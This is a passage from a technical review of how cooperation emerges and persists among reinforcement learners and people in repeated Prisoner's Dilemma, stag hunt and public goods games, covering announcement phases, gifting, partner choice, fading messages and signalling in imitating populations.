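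In the one-shot game, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating, where p is the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating therefore never earns more, however likely the other player is to cooperate, and even a pair that ended the phase cooperating 99% of the time would drift back to defection. The fast softmax learners that Dolgopolov studied can be an exception.

Learners can also choose strategies other than these two. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all 16 fixed rules that respond only to the previous round. When both players use the same rule, only three are stable over a range of values of γ:

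- Always defect is stable at any γ.
- Grim trigger is stable when γ is above (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 here.
- Win-stay, lose-shift is stable when γ is above (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1 here, so it is never stable in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. A single defection gains 2 points now and costs 2 points in the next round, when they are worth less.

Tit-for-tat isn't on the list. With γ at 0.6, a player facing tit-for-tat does better by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 7.8 instead of 7.5. With γ at 0.8, after an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns punishing each other forever, so each would do better to cooperate unconditionally. Grim trigger has neither problem and gives the same totals and thresholds as tit-for-tat in the example above.

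### How people move with experience

People who play many repeated games show a similar pattern. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants and fitted a statistical model of how often people cooperate in the first round. They used it to predict cooperation in a game equivalent to one with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. The table gives those predictions and the threshold calculated above for this game.

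| Chance of another round | Confidence needed to cooperate | First game: % cooperating | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | No confidence is enough | 49 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.895 | 6% | 62 | 69 | 81 |

The three rates start fairly close together and then move apart. Cooperation falls where mutual defection is the only stable outcome and rises where people start far above the threshold. In the middle row, people start near the boundary and the average barely moves, although the model's smooth shape may partly explain this. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found that cooperation declined to low levels with experience when no equilibrium could support it.

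In the pooled data, people also often fail to cooperate when γ is only just high enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation is common only when it is worthwhile even for someone who seriously doubts that their partner will cooperate. For Q-learners, *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) similarly relates the spread of cooperative strategies to how far the game's parameters exceed the minimum for grim trigger. A phase can therefore add the most at intermediate values of γ, because it must produce almost complete confidence when γ is barely above 0.5, and many learners would reach cooperation without it when γ is very high.

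### A passing change with a permanent result

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, give an example of a temporary change that permanently affects Q-learners, which physicists call hysteresis. Two softmax learners each choose between moves A and B. They earn 10 and 2 respectively if both choose A, 5 and 4 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. At first they mostly play B, with the first learner choosing A 5% of the time and the second 14%. Yang and colleagues then make the first learner choose more and more randomly, until the game has only one stable outcome. When they return its randomness to the original level, the first learner plays A 99.7% of the time.

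They note that an advantage of this method is that the designer's total effort is finite, whereas paying agents to cooperate would have to continue. But an outcome that is better for one learner can be worse for the other, and in this example the second learner ends up earning less than it did at the start. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, proved more generally that adjusting exploration can move learners to a worse equilibrium as well as a better one, with no limit on the size of the loss.

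Yang and colleagues' learners exchanged no messages, so an announcement phase might work merely because it disturbs the learners. In the repeated game with γ at 0.8, two learners that pick tit-for-tat or permanent defection at random are already well above the threshold of 1/7, so a spell of random play would lead them to cooperate without any promises. In the stag hunt with a safe hare, the threshold is 75%, so learners would go back to hunting hares after random play, but promises they believed could bring them above the threshold. A good experiment would compare an announcement phase with an equally long phase of random play, preferably in a game with a high threshold, such as this stag hunt.

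### Why starting values matter

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved that Q-learners that begin by always defecting can learn win-stay, lose-shift. The proof assumes that the learners remember one round, have just defected together, and share a single table of estimates. It also requires optimistic starting values and a discount factor γ above (T − R)/(R − P), so that win-stay, lose-shift is stable.

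In Bertrand and colleagues' main example, T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2, S = 1.8 and γ = 0.6. Permanent mutual defection is then worth 5 and permanent mutual cooperation 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.5. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 5 and 6.5. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 6.5 and 9 and be higher than the estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

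For example, suppose that after mutual defection the learners value cooperating at 6 and defecting at 7, and after mutual cooperation they value them at 8 and 8.5. If they never experiment, learning goes through three stages:

1. Both defect and earn 2 points a round, which is less than they expected. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 towards 5. When it drops below 6, both cooperate.
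2. After mutual cooperation, defecting still has the higher estimate, so they alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 towards 6.5.
3. When that estimate drops below 8, they start cooperating after mutual cooperation too. The estimate for doing so rises towards 9, and they cooperate from then on.

The shared table matters because it makes both learners switch in the same round. If they had separate tables, one might switch first and earn only the sucker's payoff. Bertrand and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

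The result for learners that do experiment is also weaker. If the learning rate and the rate of experiments are small enough, the learners very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or a rule called lose-shift, under which a player cooperates only after mutual defection. Two lose-shift players cooperate in only half the rounds. In simulations, cooperation disappeared when the rate of experiments reached 0.2.

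The theorem does not apply to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, where win-stay, lose-shift is never stable. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 3.5 instead of 3, the condition would hold for γ above 0.6.

A temporary phase can supply the optimistic starting values. Suppose a pair in Bertrand and colleagues' game has settled on defection and no longer experiments. It values defecting at 5 and cooperating at 4.8, and nothing in its experience will change this. Bertrand and colleagues suggest preparing learners with a spell of completely random play, which in this game would bring the estimates to 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating. The learners still prefer to defect, but mutual defection now disappoints them. With a learning rate of 0.1, a pair with a shared table would defect for three rounds, alternate for six and cooperate in every round from the tenth. (These values fall outside the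 limits in the theorem, so those limits are sufficient but not always necessary.)

Bertrand and colleagues also tried this preparation on neural networks. The networks trained for 500 iterations against a random opponent, then played against themselves while gradually experimenting less. They switched from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. An announcement phase could have a similar effect if it left the learners with high enough estimates of cooperation's value when the messages stopped.

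### What can undo the effect

#### Continued exploration

Cooperation that outlasts a phase may mean only that the learners have not yet discovered the gain from defecting. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a memoryless learner that values cooperation at 3 and defection at 1 will cooperate forever if it never tries defecting. Usui and Ueda found a related problem when a Q-learner with a discount factor γ of 0.2 played against grim trigger. Always defecting was the best reply, but the learner adopted grim trigger because it could exploit its partner only once per repeated game and so learned too little about the payoff from defecting. When the partner made mistakes in 1% of its moves, the learner learned to defect.

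Too much exploration can destroy cooperation that would otherwise be stable. Suppose each player departs from its rule in 5% of rounds, as the Q-learners in the first worked example did. Two players using the one-round version of grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, would both cooperate in 2.5% of rounds in the long run, because one departure starts mutual defection and it lasts until both players depart in the same round. With win-stay, lose-shift, they would both cooperate in 82% of rounds, because they return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Exploration is therefore a serious problem in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, where grim trigger is the only stable cooperative rule of this kind.

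Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion for a process in which more successful strategies spread. When patient players make occasional mistakes, unforgiving strategies never reliably have large basins of attraction. High exploration can also remove the effect of past conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (2025), Q-learners deciding whether to vaccinate responded late to changes in the cost of vaccination, but this lag disappeared when they chose randomly enough.

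#### Forgetting

At a learning rate (α) of 0.1, about a tenth of a Q-learner's original estimate for a move remains after 22 updates, while at 0.5 less than a tenth remains after four. A few bad rounds can therefore erase what a fast learner gained from the phase.

In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found high cooperation when learners updated slowly and gave the future a lot of weight. Those learners behaved much like win-stay, lose-shift players. Learners that updated quickly and gave the future little weight ended up always defecting. Ding and colleagues also found that learners became tolerant of defection before cooperation broke down, which suggests that learners should learn to retaliate as well as to cooperate during the phase. Forgetting helped Alexander's learners, but they could keep inventing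 new signals, which learners can't do once the channel has closed.

One protection is to learn more slowly from disappointments than from gains, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes as a way to cope with other agents' experiments. If a learner values cooperation at 3 and its partner defects once, an ordinary update with a learning rate (α) of 0.75 cuts the estimate to 0.75. A separate rate of 0.1 for losses would cut it only to 2.7. But the same rule would preserve a high estimate for defection after the learner had exploited someone for 5 points. The rule suits the stag hunt better, because mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff there. It is also a special training rule, so learners that kept using it after the phase would not have returned to ordinary learning.

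#### New partners

A learner that has been through the phase may later meet partners that have not. If those partners always defect and γ is 0.8, tit-for-tat remains worthwhile only if more than one in seven of all the learner's partners reciprocate. If γ is 0.6, more than half must reciprocate. These figures assume that each pair stays together for a whole repeated game. If partners change every round, a player can't punish the partner who defected, and the game is much closer to the one-shot version.

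Changing partners can also alter which strategies learners adopt. Kasberger and colleagues found that Q-learners with fixed partners often learned win-stay, lose-shift and hardly ever learned grim trigger. When learners in larger groups changed partners between repeated games, grim trigger became common. Cooperation might then survive the change of partners but become more vulnerable to accidental defections.

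#### A motive that ends with the phase

An added motive can make cooperation stable during the phase without keeping it stable afterwards. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, learners given an aversion to being ahead can settle on cooperation. When the designer removes that aversion, exploiting a cooperator yields a payoff of 5 again, and the learners drift back to defection.

In the repeated game with γ = 0.8, the motive could be temporary, because once both learners reciprocate, the game's own payoffs are enough to keep them reciprocating. In the one-shot game, cooperation may also last if the designer stops the messages but keeps the motive, but this would not show that cooperation survives ordinary learning.

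#### Policies that depend on the messages

Learners may come to cooperate only in response to promises. A Q-learner that keeps separate estimates for each message uses a different set when no message arrives. If it received a message in every round of the phase, its no-message estimates haven't changed since before the phase, so it goes straight back to defecting once the phase ends.

The result could be even worse if players were free to stay silent during the phase. If cooperators usually promised to cooperate and defectors usually said nothing, learners would have good reason to treat silence as a warning. Once the channel closed, every partner would seem about to defect. A designer could reduce this risk by closing the channel in some randomly chosen rounds of the phase, so that learners also practice cooperating without messages. Neural networks might carry over more of what they learned,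 because they use many of the same connections with or without a message, although the missing input may disrupt them.

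## Experiments in which the phase ends

No published experiment appears to give self-interested learners a phase of announced intentions, then return them to ordinary learning and compare agents with different intrinsic motivations. Researchers have worked on parts of the question. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave the computer scientist Joseph Halpern $123,682 for a project from 2023 to 2025. Its aims included finding ways for agents to signal their intentions and to reward or punish each other according to how reliable those signals are.

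The closest experiments with learners have a temporary phase, but the learners exchange something other than announcements. In the closest experiments with people, the participants do make promises and then stop communicating, but they also bring their own motives, which the experimenter can't remove.

### Rehearsing how the other would respond

Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018), in *Learning through probing*, let learners rehearse before they learn how to play. The game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and agents can see the last four rounds. Each agent has two neural networks: a probe, which takes part in the rehearsal, and a player, which learns the final behaviour. Training goes as follows:

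1. The two probes play each other, mostly at random, and store what happens.
2. The program sorts the stored rounds into four groups, one for each pair of moves.
3. For each group, both probes learn from its rounds and then play on, learning again after every round, for five updates. The rewards along the way show what tends to follow from that pair of moves once both agents have adapted to it.
4. The program resets the probes and replaces the original rewards with adjusted ones.
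5. The players learn from the adjusted rewards by Q-learning.

The adjusted reward is

adjusted reward = r₁ + ηr₂ + η²r₃ + η³r₄ + η⁴r₅

where r₁ to r₅ are the rewards in the five rounds. The parameter η (eta), between 0 and 1, sets how much the player takes the partner's adaptation into account. When η is 0, only the first reward counts and the method is ordinary Q-learning. Anastassacos and Musolesi chose five updates because shorter rehearsals gave more variable results and longer ones made little difference.

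Suppose a partner is cooperating, and a single defection would make both agents defect from the next round on. Defecting then brings rewards of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while cooperating brings 3 each time. With η at 0.5, the adjusted reward is 5.9 for defecting and 5.8 for cooperating. With η at 0.9, it is 8.1 for defecting and 12.3 for cooperating. The two are equal when η is about 0.52. If the partner takes one round longer to retaliate, the break-even value rises to about 0.85. (These sums leave out everything after the fifth round.)

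In the experiment, the threshold was about 0.7. Agents with η at 0.99 learned to cooperate consistently, while agents with η at 0.5 or 0.01 learned to defect. Ordinary Q-learners defected every time. A third kind of learner, which predicted its partner's next move, learned to defect fastest. As its partner became more likely to defect, this learner predicted more defection, which gave it more reason to defect too.

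Anastassacos and Musolesi's agents benefited from information about how their partner's behaviour would change in response to their own. An announcement could give similar information by stating a rule, such as "I will cooperate for as long as you do". "I will cooperate" is only a forecast of the speaker's next move, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma a better forecast doesn't help.

The rehearsal differs from an announcement phase because the probes reveal how they learn instead of stating an intention, and they have no opportunity to lie. The rehearsal is therefore closer to the conversations in Bachi and colleagues' model, in which players find out each other's real strategies, than to cheap talk.

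The agents also never return to ordinary learning, because after the rehearsal ends, the players keep learning from rewards that it has changed. The agents with η at 0.01 come closest to ordinary learning. They went through the same rehearsal, then learned from almost unchanged rewards, and they defected. However, this doesn't fully test whether an early phase can have a lasting effect, because the player networks had not learned to cooperate before they began learning from those rewards.

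Agents using the method cooperated selectively. Against tit-for-tat, they earned 300 points over 100 rounds, the same as they would from constant mutual cooperation. Against a strategy called Sneaky, which defects after three cooperative moves in a row but is otherwise easy to exploit, they earned 385.

### Temporary partners

Anastassacos and Musolesi also got ordinary Q-learners to cooperate, without rehearsals or adjusted rewards, by changing whom they played. They put two Q-learners in a small population and added fixed tit-for-tat players one at a time. Each agent met randomly chosen opponents for matches of 20 rounds. When the two learners played only each other, both learned to defect. Adding one tit-for-tat player improved their results significantly, and adding two led both to cooperate consistently.

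The payoffs alone can't explain why the second tit-for-tat player was needed. Over 20 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 60 points each, while a permanent defector earns 24 against tit-for-tat and 20 against another defector. Tit-for-tat earns 19 against a permanent defector. A learner choosing between these two strategies therefore does better with tit-for-tat if more than one in 37 of its opponents reciprocate. With a single tit-for-tat player in the population, half of each learner's opponents already did. This was hard to learn because a defector could collect 5 points at a time from the other learner while it was still experimenting.

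Other fixed partners worked less well. When the population included Sneaky, one learner picked up some cooperative behaviour and earned almost nothing, while the other mostly defected. Adding two tit-for-tat players helped, but one learner still exploited the other. A strategy called Punisher, which responds to a defection by defecting for a while, did not produce cooperation, perhaps because the length of the punishment depends on the opponent's whole record and is harder to learn from.

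The tit-for-tat players stayed until the end, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they left. That would depend on whether the learners had come to reciprocate or to always cooperate, which earn the same against tit-for-tat. Two learners that reciprocated could go on cooperating once they were alone. If both always cooperated, the first to try defecting would earn 5 points a round without being punished.

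*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) goes further, with a sequence of partners that does end. The agents can adapt to a partner during an episode, a single long run of rounds, as well as learning slowly from one episode to the next. Training has three stages:

1. An agent plays many random fixed strategies. It learns to work out which one it is facing and to switch to the best reply before the episode ends.
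2. A new agent trains against a frozen copy of the first. It learns extortion, which means playing so that the partner does best by cooperating even though the extorter gets more of the benefit.
3. Two extorters play each other and keep learning. Each puts pressure on the other, and both become more cooperative, within episodes and over the course of training.

In a simpler version, agents that trained throughout against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also came to cooperate. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. So varied partners can lead learners to cooperate rather than defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in the staged version cooperation grew after the fixed partners were removed.

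These agents exchanged no messages, so an experiment on announcements should compare the announcement phase with both a phase of varied partners and the phase of random play suggested earlier.

### Gifts that learners give up

Sending a message doesn't reduce a learner's reward, so learners have no reason to stop, and a designer has to end an announcement phase by closing the channel. But learners can end a phase of gifts themselves. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), each agent chooses a move and, at the same time, decides whether to give the other agent 10 points. A gift moves points from the giver to the receiver, so it leaves the total reward unchanged but, unlike cheap talk, directly changes what each agent earns.

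In a one-shot game, gifts must disappear at equilibrium:

1. Compare any move made with a gift to the same move made without one.
2. With the gift, the agent gets its payoff from the game, minus 10, plus whatever the other agent gives. Without it, the agent gets the same payoff plus whatever the other gives.
3. The other agent decides at the same time, so its move and its gift are the same in both cases.
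4. Not giving therefore earns exactly 10 points more, whatever the other agent does, and no agent gives at equilibrium. The equilibria that remain are those of the original game.

The argument is very similar to the proof that promises can't produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and it rules out gifts as a solution to that game too. In a stag hunt, however, gifts might affect which existing equilibrium the learners reach.

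Wang and colleagues tested this in stag hunts where two hunters earn 2 points each, foraging always earns 1, and hunting alone earns r, which is negative. Hunting is the better choice when the chance p that the other agent hunts satisfies

2p + r(1 − p) > 1, or p > (1 − r)/(2 − r)

They trained pairs of neural networks with a form of Q-learning, using 1,024 random starting points for each version of the game. The table shows how many runs ended with all agents hunting.

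| Stag hunt | Break-even chance of the other hunting | Without gifts (%) | With gifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (r = −10) | 0.917 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Medium risk (r = −6) | 0.875 | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| Low risk (r = −2) | 0.75 | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| Medium risk, three agents | 0.875 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Medium risk, four agents | 0.875 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Medium risk, repeated for ten rounds | – | 0.0 | 19.7 |

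Gifts helped most where hunting was riskiest. The small drop in the low-risk game could be due to chance, although Wang and colleagues suggest that having more actions to explore makes learning harder. Even with gifts, about four in five pairs ended up foraging.

In one run that Wang and colleagues plotted, both agents gave gifts often at first, then less and less, and finally hunted together without gifts. Both were self-interested learners with no added motive. Their cooperation can outlast the gifts because mutual hunting is stable on its own. The repeated game is less clear, because an agent can make its later moves depend on earlier gifts. The proof doesn't cover that case, so continued gifts might be sustaining some of the cooperation there.

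#### Why the gifts helped

Wang and colleagues explain that gifts make hunting less risky. In the medium-risk game, an agent that hunts alone gets −6, or 4 if it also receives a gift. This explanation seems incomplete, because a gift also adds 10 points for an agent that forages. The giver chooses without seeing the receiver's move, so on average its gifts don't change the difference in payoff between hunting and foraging.

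Their mathematical model of learning suggests another explanation. In it, the weight on each choice grows at a rate equal to how often the agent makes that choice, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the agent's average reward. Suppose both agents hunt without giving 40% of the time, and spend 20% each on foraging without giving, hunting with a gift and foraging with a gift. Leaving out gifts received, which add the same amount to every choice, hunting without giving earns −1.2 and foraging without giving earns 1. The agents give so often that their average is −4.32. The weight on hunting without giving therefore grows at 0.4 × 3.12 = 1.25, and the weight on foraging without giving at 0.2 × 5.32 = 1.06. The weight on hunting grows faster, even though hunting earns less, because the agents already hunt more often.

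This advantage disappears as the agents stop giving, and they go on hunting together only if they are hunting often enough by then. The calculation applies to the model and not directly to the neural networks. In the networks, large and irregular gifts may also have made early rewards so noisy that more pairs tried hunting for longer. With gifts, the three two-agent games ended in hunting at nearly the same rate (19% to 22%), although the games differed greatly in risk. That would make sense if gifts mainly disrupted the usual drift towards foraging. A comparison with random bonuses and fines of the same size would help to settle this.

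### Fading the messages out

Ending messages abruptly can disrupt neural networks trained to rely on them. In *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoid this by removing messages gradually. Their agents fight as a team in the video game StarCraft II. Early in training, the agents share information about what they have seen. Each agent also learns to reconstruct this information from its own observations. The program gives each agent a mixture of the real and reconstructed information, and steadily reduces the real share until none is left.

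By the end of training, the agents performed about as well as agents that communicated throughout, and did better in one of the six battles. So messages can help in training even if they won't be available later, as long as the agents learn to do without them.

But these agents shared a team reward, so none had a reason to lie or defect. In a social dilemma, the same method would teach an agent to predict what its partner would have announced. An accurate prediction could replace a promise in a stag hunt, but in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma it would help no more than a promise would.

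### People who can no longer talk

Experiments with people come closer to real announcements. In repeated public goods games without communication, contributions often fall towards zero. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Communication and Free-Riding Behavior*, found that communication significantly improved group outcomes. They also studied groups with a history of communication, whose situation closely resembles the period after an announcement phase.

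In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let one member of each group send a free-form text message to the others. Contributions rose substantially and varied less. The effect on contributions persisted even when the member could write only once.

This is hard to explain by self-interest alone. If players care only about money and know which round is the last, none of them contributes in that round. They then have nothing to gain by contributing in the round before, and so on back to the start. A dislike of breaking promises isn't enough to explain the result either, because the members who only read the message had promised nothing. They may have contributed because they like to cooperate if others do, and they expected others to contribute.

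Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, study people who share a limited resource, such as a fishery or an irrigation system. They dispute the common assumption that people can't make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. An earlier version of the study (1991) compares groups that could communicate only once with groups that could communicate repeatedly, which separates the effect of having talked from the effect of still being able to talk. In other groups, members could punish each other, with or without communication.

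#### One conversation or many

Anwar and Georgalos (2026) make the same comparison in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played seven repeated games each. Most played against a chatbot based on the language model GPT-5.2. Each game continued after every round with probability 0.8, so games lasted five rounds on average. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0.

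People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not chat, 84% when they could chat only before the first round, and 85% when they could chat before every round. The effect of a single chat appeared in the first round and did not fade as people played more games.

Cooperation was already stable in this game without talk. Two grim-trigger players would average 150 points each, while a permanent defector would average 105 against grim trigger and 85 against another defector. Grim trigger averages 68 against a permanent defector, so it is the better of the two strategies for anyone who is more than 27% sure the other player will use it. So talk only had to make people moderately optimistic that the other player would cooperate, and many people cooperated without it.

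When people could chat only once, about one in five of their statements set out a rule for the rest of the game, compared with about 3% when they could chat before every round. A rule remains useful after the conversation ends because it covers situations that haven't arisen yet, and it is also the kind of information that helped the probing agents. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out the punishment they had announced only about half the time. Such threats would be less likely to deter a learner that discovered this.

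The chatbot's behavior may partly explain these results. It opened by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, so players had little to repair in later conversations. In a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler that Anwar and Georgalos describe, both players were human. Talking before the game raised cooperation by 53 percentage points, and talking before every round raised it further. But those players saw each other's moves through signals that were wrong 10% of the time. At least one of the two players can therefore be expected to get a false signal in 19% of rounds, which gives them more to clear up. The difference between the two studies could come from the type of partner, the false signals or both.

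Anwar and Georgalos also cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, which found no statistically clear difference between talking beforehand and talking throughout. They cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet as evidence that communication is one of the strongest influences on cooperation between people. Overall, people often don't need to keep talking to keep cooperating. But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma studies, the silence was short, and people talked again before the next game.

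### How the designs compare

| Design | What passed between the players | What stopped | Play afterwards | Could cooperation be stable without the phase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | How each adapts to the other | Rehearsals, but not adjusted rewards | Test games of 20 rounds | Yes, in the repeated game |
| Tit-for-tat partners | Moves | Nothing | None | Yes, in the repeated game |
| Staged partners | Moves | Play against fixed partners | Further training together | Yes, in the repeated game |
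| Gifts | Points | Giving, by the learners' own choice | Rest of training | Yes |
| Faded messages | Observations | Messages | End of training | Yes, because the team shared its reward |
| Chat before a repeated game | Free-form text | Chat, until the next game | Five rounds on average | Yes |
| One message to a group | Free-form text | Messages | Later rounds | Not for purely selfish players who know the last round |

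Apart from the public goods experiment, where people's own motives probably mattered, every case of lasting cooperation comes from a setting in which cooperation could be stable without the phase. The theory of basins of attraction predicts this, but these results are not a strong test of it. None of the experiments included a stronger test, which would put the same learners through the same phase in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation should decay once the phase ends.

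Most of the players had also not settled on defection before the phase began. The gifting networks started with random values, and the people in the chat experiment could talk before each game. It may be much easier to prevent defection than to reverse it, although Bertrand and colleagues' networks did reverse it. To test whether announcements can turn defection into cooperation, an experiment should let the learners settle on defection first.

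How long play must continue after the phase depends on the learning rate α. In Bertrand and colleagues' model, when two learners keep cooperating, the gap between their estimate and its final value shrinks by a fraction α(1 − γ) each round. With γ at 0.6, the gap halves in about 17 rounds if α is 0.1, but takes over 1,700 rounds to halve if α is 0.001. They also proved that the time needed to switch strategies scales with 1/α. If an experiment followed slow learners for 1,000 rounds, a slow return to defection could therefore look like lasting cooperation.

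The largest gap is that none of the experiments in the table compared learners with different intrinsic motivations or removed a motive at the end of the phase. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* did vary a motive, the introspective reward, alongside public reputations, but the reputations remained available throughout. Cooperation rose as the motive became stronger, then fell when it was too strong, because the extra reward made learning noisier. An experiment that tried each motive at only one strength could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

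## Signals of intent in populations that copy success

Agents can also learn by copying others. In models of imitation, each agent in a population follows a fixed strategy, plays various partners and occasionally compares its earnings with another agent's. If the other agent has earned more, the first will probably adopt the other agent's strategy, so strategies that earn more become more common. Researchers call this evolution, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* points out that it need not be biological and can be a change in beliefs and norms.

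A common rule for copying is

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (other's earnings − own earnings)))

where s sets how strongly earnings matter. With s at 1, an agent copies someone who earns 1 point more 73% of the time, and someone who earns 1 point less 27% of the time. With s at 10, it almost always copies the first and almost never the second. Occasionally an agent adopts a random strategy instead, which these models call a mutation.

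An imitator copies a whole strategy, including the signals it sends and its responses to other agents' signals. A signal can therefore spread together with the habit of cooperating with those who send it.

### The secret handshake

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson showed how a few newcomers with a signal of their own could displace a population stuck at a worse outcome in games with several stable outcomes, such as the stag hunt. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation isn't stable, in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*.

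Suppose that everyone in a large population defects in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, nobody sends signals, and partners meet at random. The population can then go through a cycle:

1. A few newcomers send a signal, cooperate with anyone who sends it and defect against everyone else. They earn 1 from the old defectors and 3 from each other. If they make up a share x of the population, they average 1 + 2x, while the defectors average 1. Others copy them until everyone signals and cooperates.
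2. An imitator sends the signal and defects. If imitators make up a share y, they average 5 − 4y, while the cooperators average 3 − 3y. The imitators always earn more, so they spread until everyone defects again.
3. Newcomers with a different signal can now start the cycle again.

The first step works only if the existing population leaves at least one message unused, because the newcomers otherwise have no way to recognise each other (*Coevolution of deception and preferences*, 2020). Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, avoid this problem by making the signal slightly reduce the sender's payoff, so that nobody sends it without a reason. The reduction has to be very small, because in the example above a group making up 1% of the population gains only 0.02 points a round from its handshake.

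### What decides how long cooperation lasts

Wiseman and Yilankaya calculated that the population cooperates half the time on average when mutations are extremely rare. The abstract of the published version, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (2001), makes the weaker claim that it cooperates a positive fraction of the time. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last a long time. It generally did better when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when defecting alone brought only a small gain. In some cases, however, raising the payoff for defecting alone increased cooperation.

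Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, modelled a finite population whose signals had no built-in meaning, and found that making more signals available benefited cooperators. One possible reason is that more signals make it harder for a defector to match the cooperators' signal by chance. If each mutant picks its signal at random, a defector has a 50% chance of matching when there are two signals, but only 10% when there are ten. The protection is weaker if a mutant can keep the cooperators' signal and change only its response.

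Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with 100 signals, each costing between 0 and 0.5 points. In a population of 1,800 agents with random partners, cooperation survived, but defection was more common. The most frequent outcome was that one agent cooperated and the other defected. Signals spread while they attracted cooperation and declined once defectors learned to exploit them. In a stag hunt, by contrast, nearly everyone cooperated and the population settled on a few low-cost signals.

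Abolhasani and colleagues also analysed a simplified model to see what sustained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this model, the signals agents send are unrelated to how they respond to signals, and cooperation disappeared. As in the game without messages, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating, where p is the share of all moves that are cooperative. Cooperation survived when the researchers added a bonus of up to 1.4 points for cooperating with senders of rare signals. For a very rare signal, this bonus exceeds the gain from defecting when p is below 40%.

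The researchers added the bonus by hand, so the result shows that some protection for rare signals would be enough, but not that the full simulation protects them in this way. Inheritance could plausibly provide the protection, because agents that share a new signal are often copies of the same recent ancestor and so respond to it in the same way.

#### A handshake that becomes unnecessary

A handshake can also start cooperation that later continues without signals. Heller and Mohlin study populations in which each agent sees at least two of its partner's past moves. They sketch how cooperation could become stable in games where defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, where defecting gains 2 points against a defector and 1 against a cooperator. The population changes in three steps:

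1. Agents with a secret handshake displace the defectors.
2. Other agents keep sending the signal but no longer pay to check their partner's. They look at the partner's past moves instead, cooperating if they see no defections and defecting if they see two or more.
3. Others stop sending the signal too, which saves its cost, and everyone continues to cooperate on the basis of past moves.

This resembles an announcement phase that ends by itself, with cooperation continuing afterward. But it doesn't work in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Heller and Mohlin expect populations in such games to keep switching between cooperation and defection.

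### Eight strategies for one announcement

Three recent studies led by the computer scientist Zhao Song replace meaningless signals with an announced intention. They use the announcement stage introduced earlier, in which agents either announce cooperation or stay silent. Each of the eight strategies has a code whose first letter is A for announcing or N for staying silent, and whose last two letters give the agent's responses to an announcement and to silence.

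| Code | Name | If partner announces | If partner is silent | Keeps its own promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | Unconditional cooperator | Cooperate | Cooperate | Always |
| ACD | Conditional cooperator | Cooperate | Defect | If the partner also promises |
| ADC | Paradoxical cooperator | Defect | Cooperate | Only if the partner is silent |
| ADD | Strategic defector | Defect | Defect | Never |
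| NCC | Silent cooperator | Cooperate | Cooperate | Makes none |
| NCD | Conditional defector | Cooperate | Defect | Makes none |
| NDC | Suspicious cooperator | Defect | Cooperate | Makes none |
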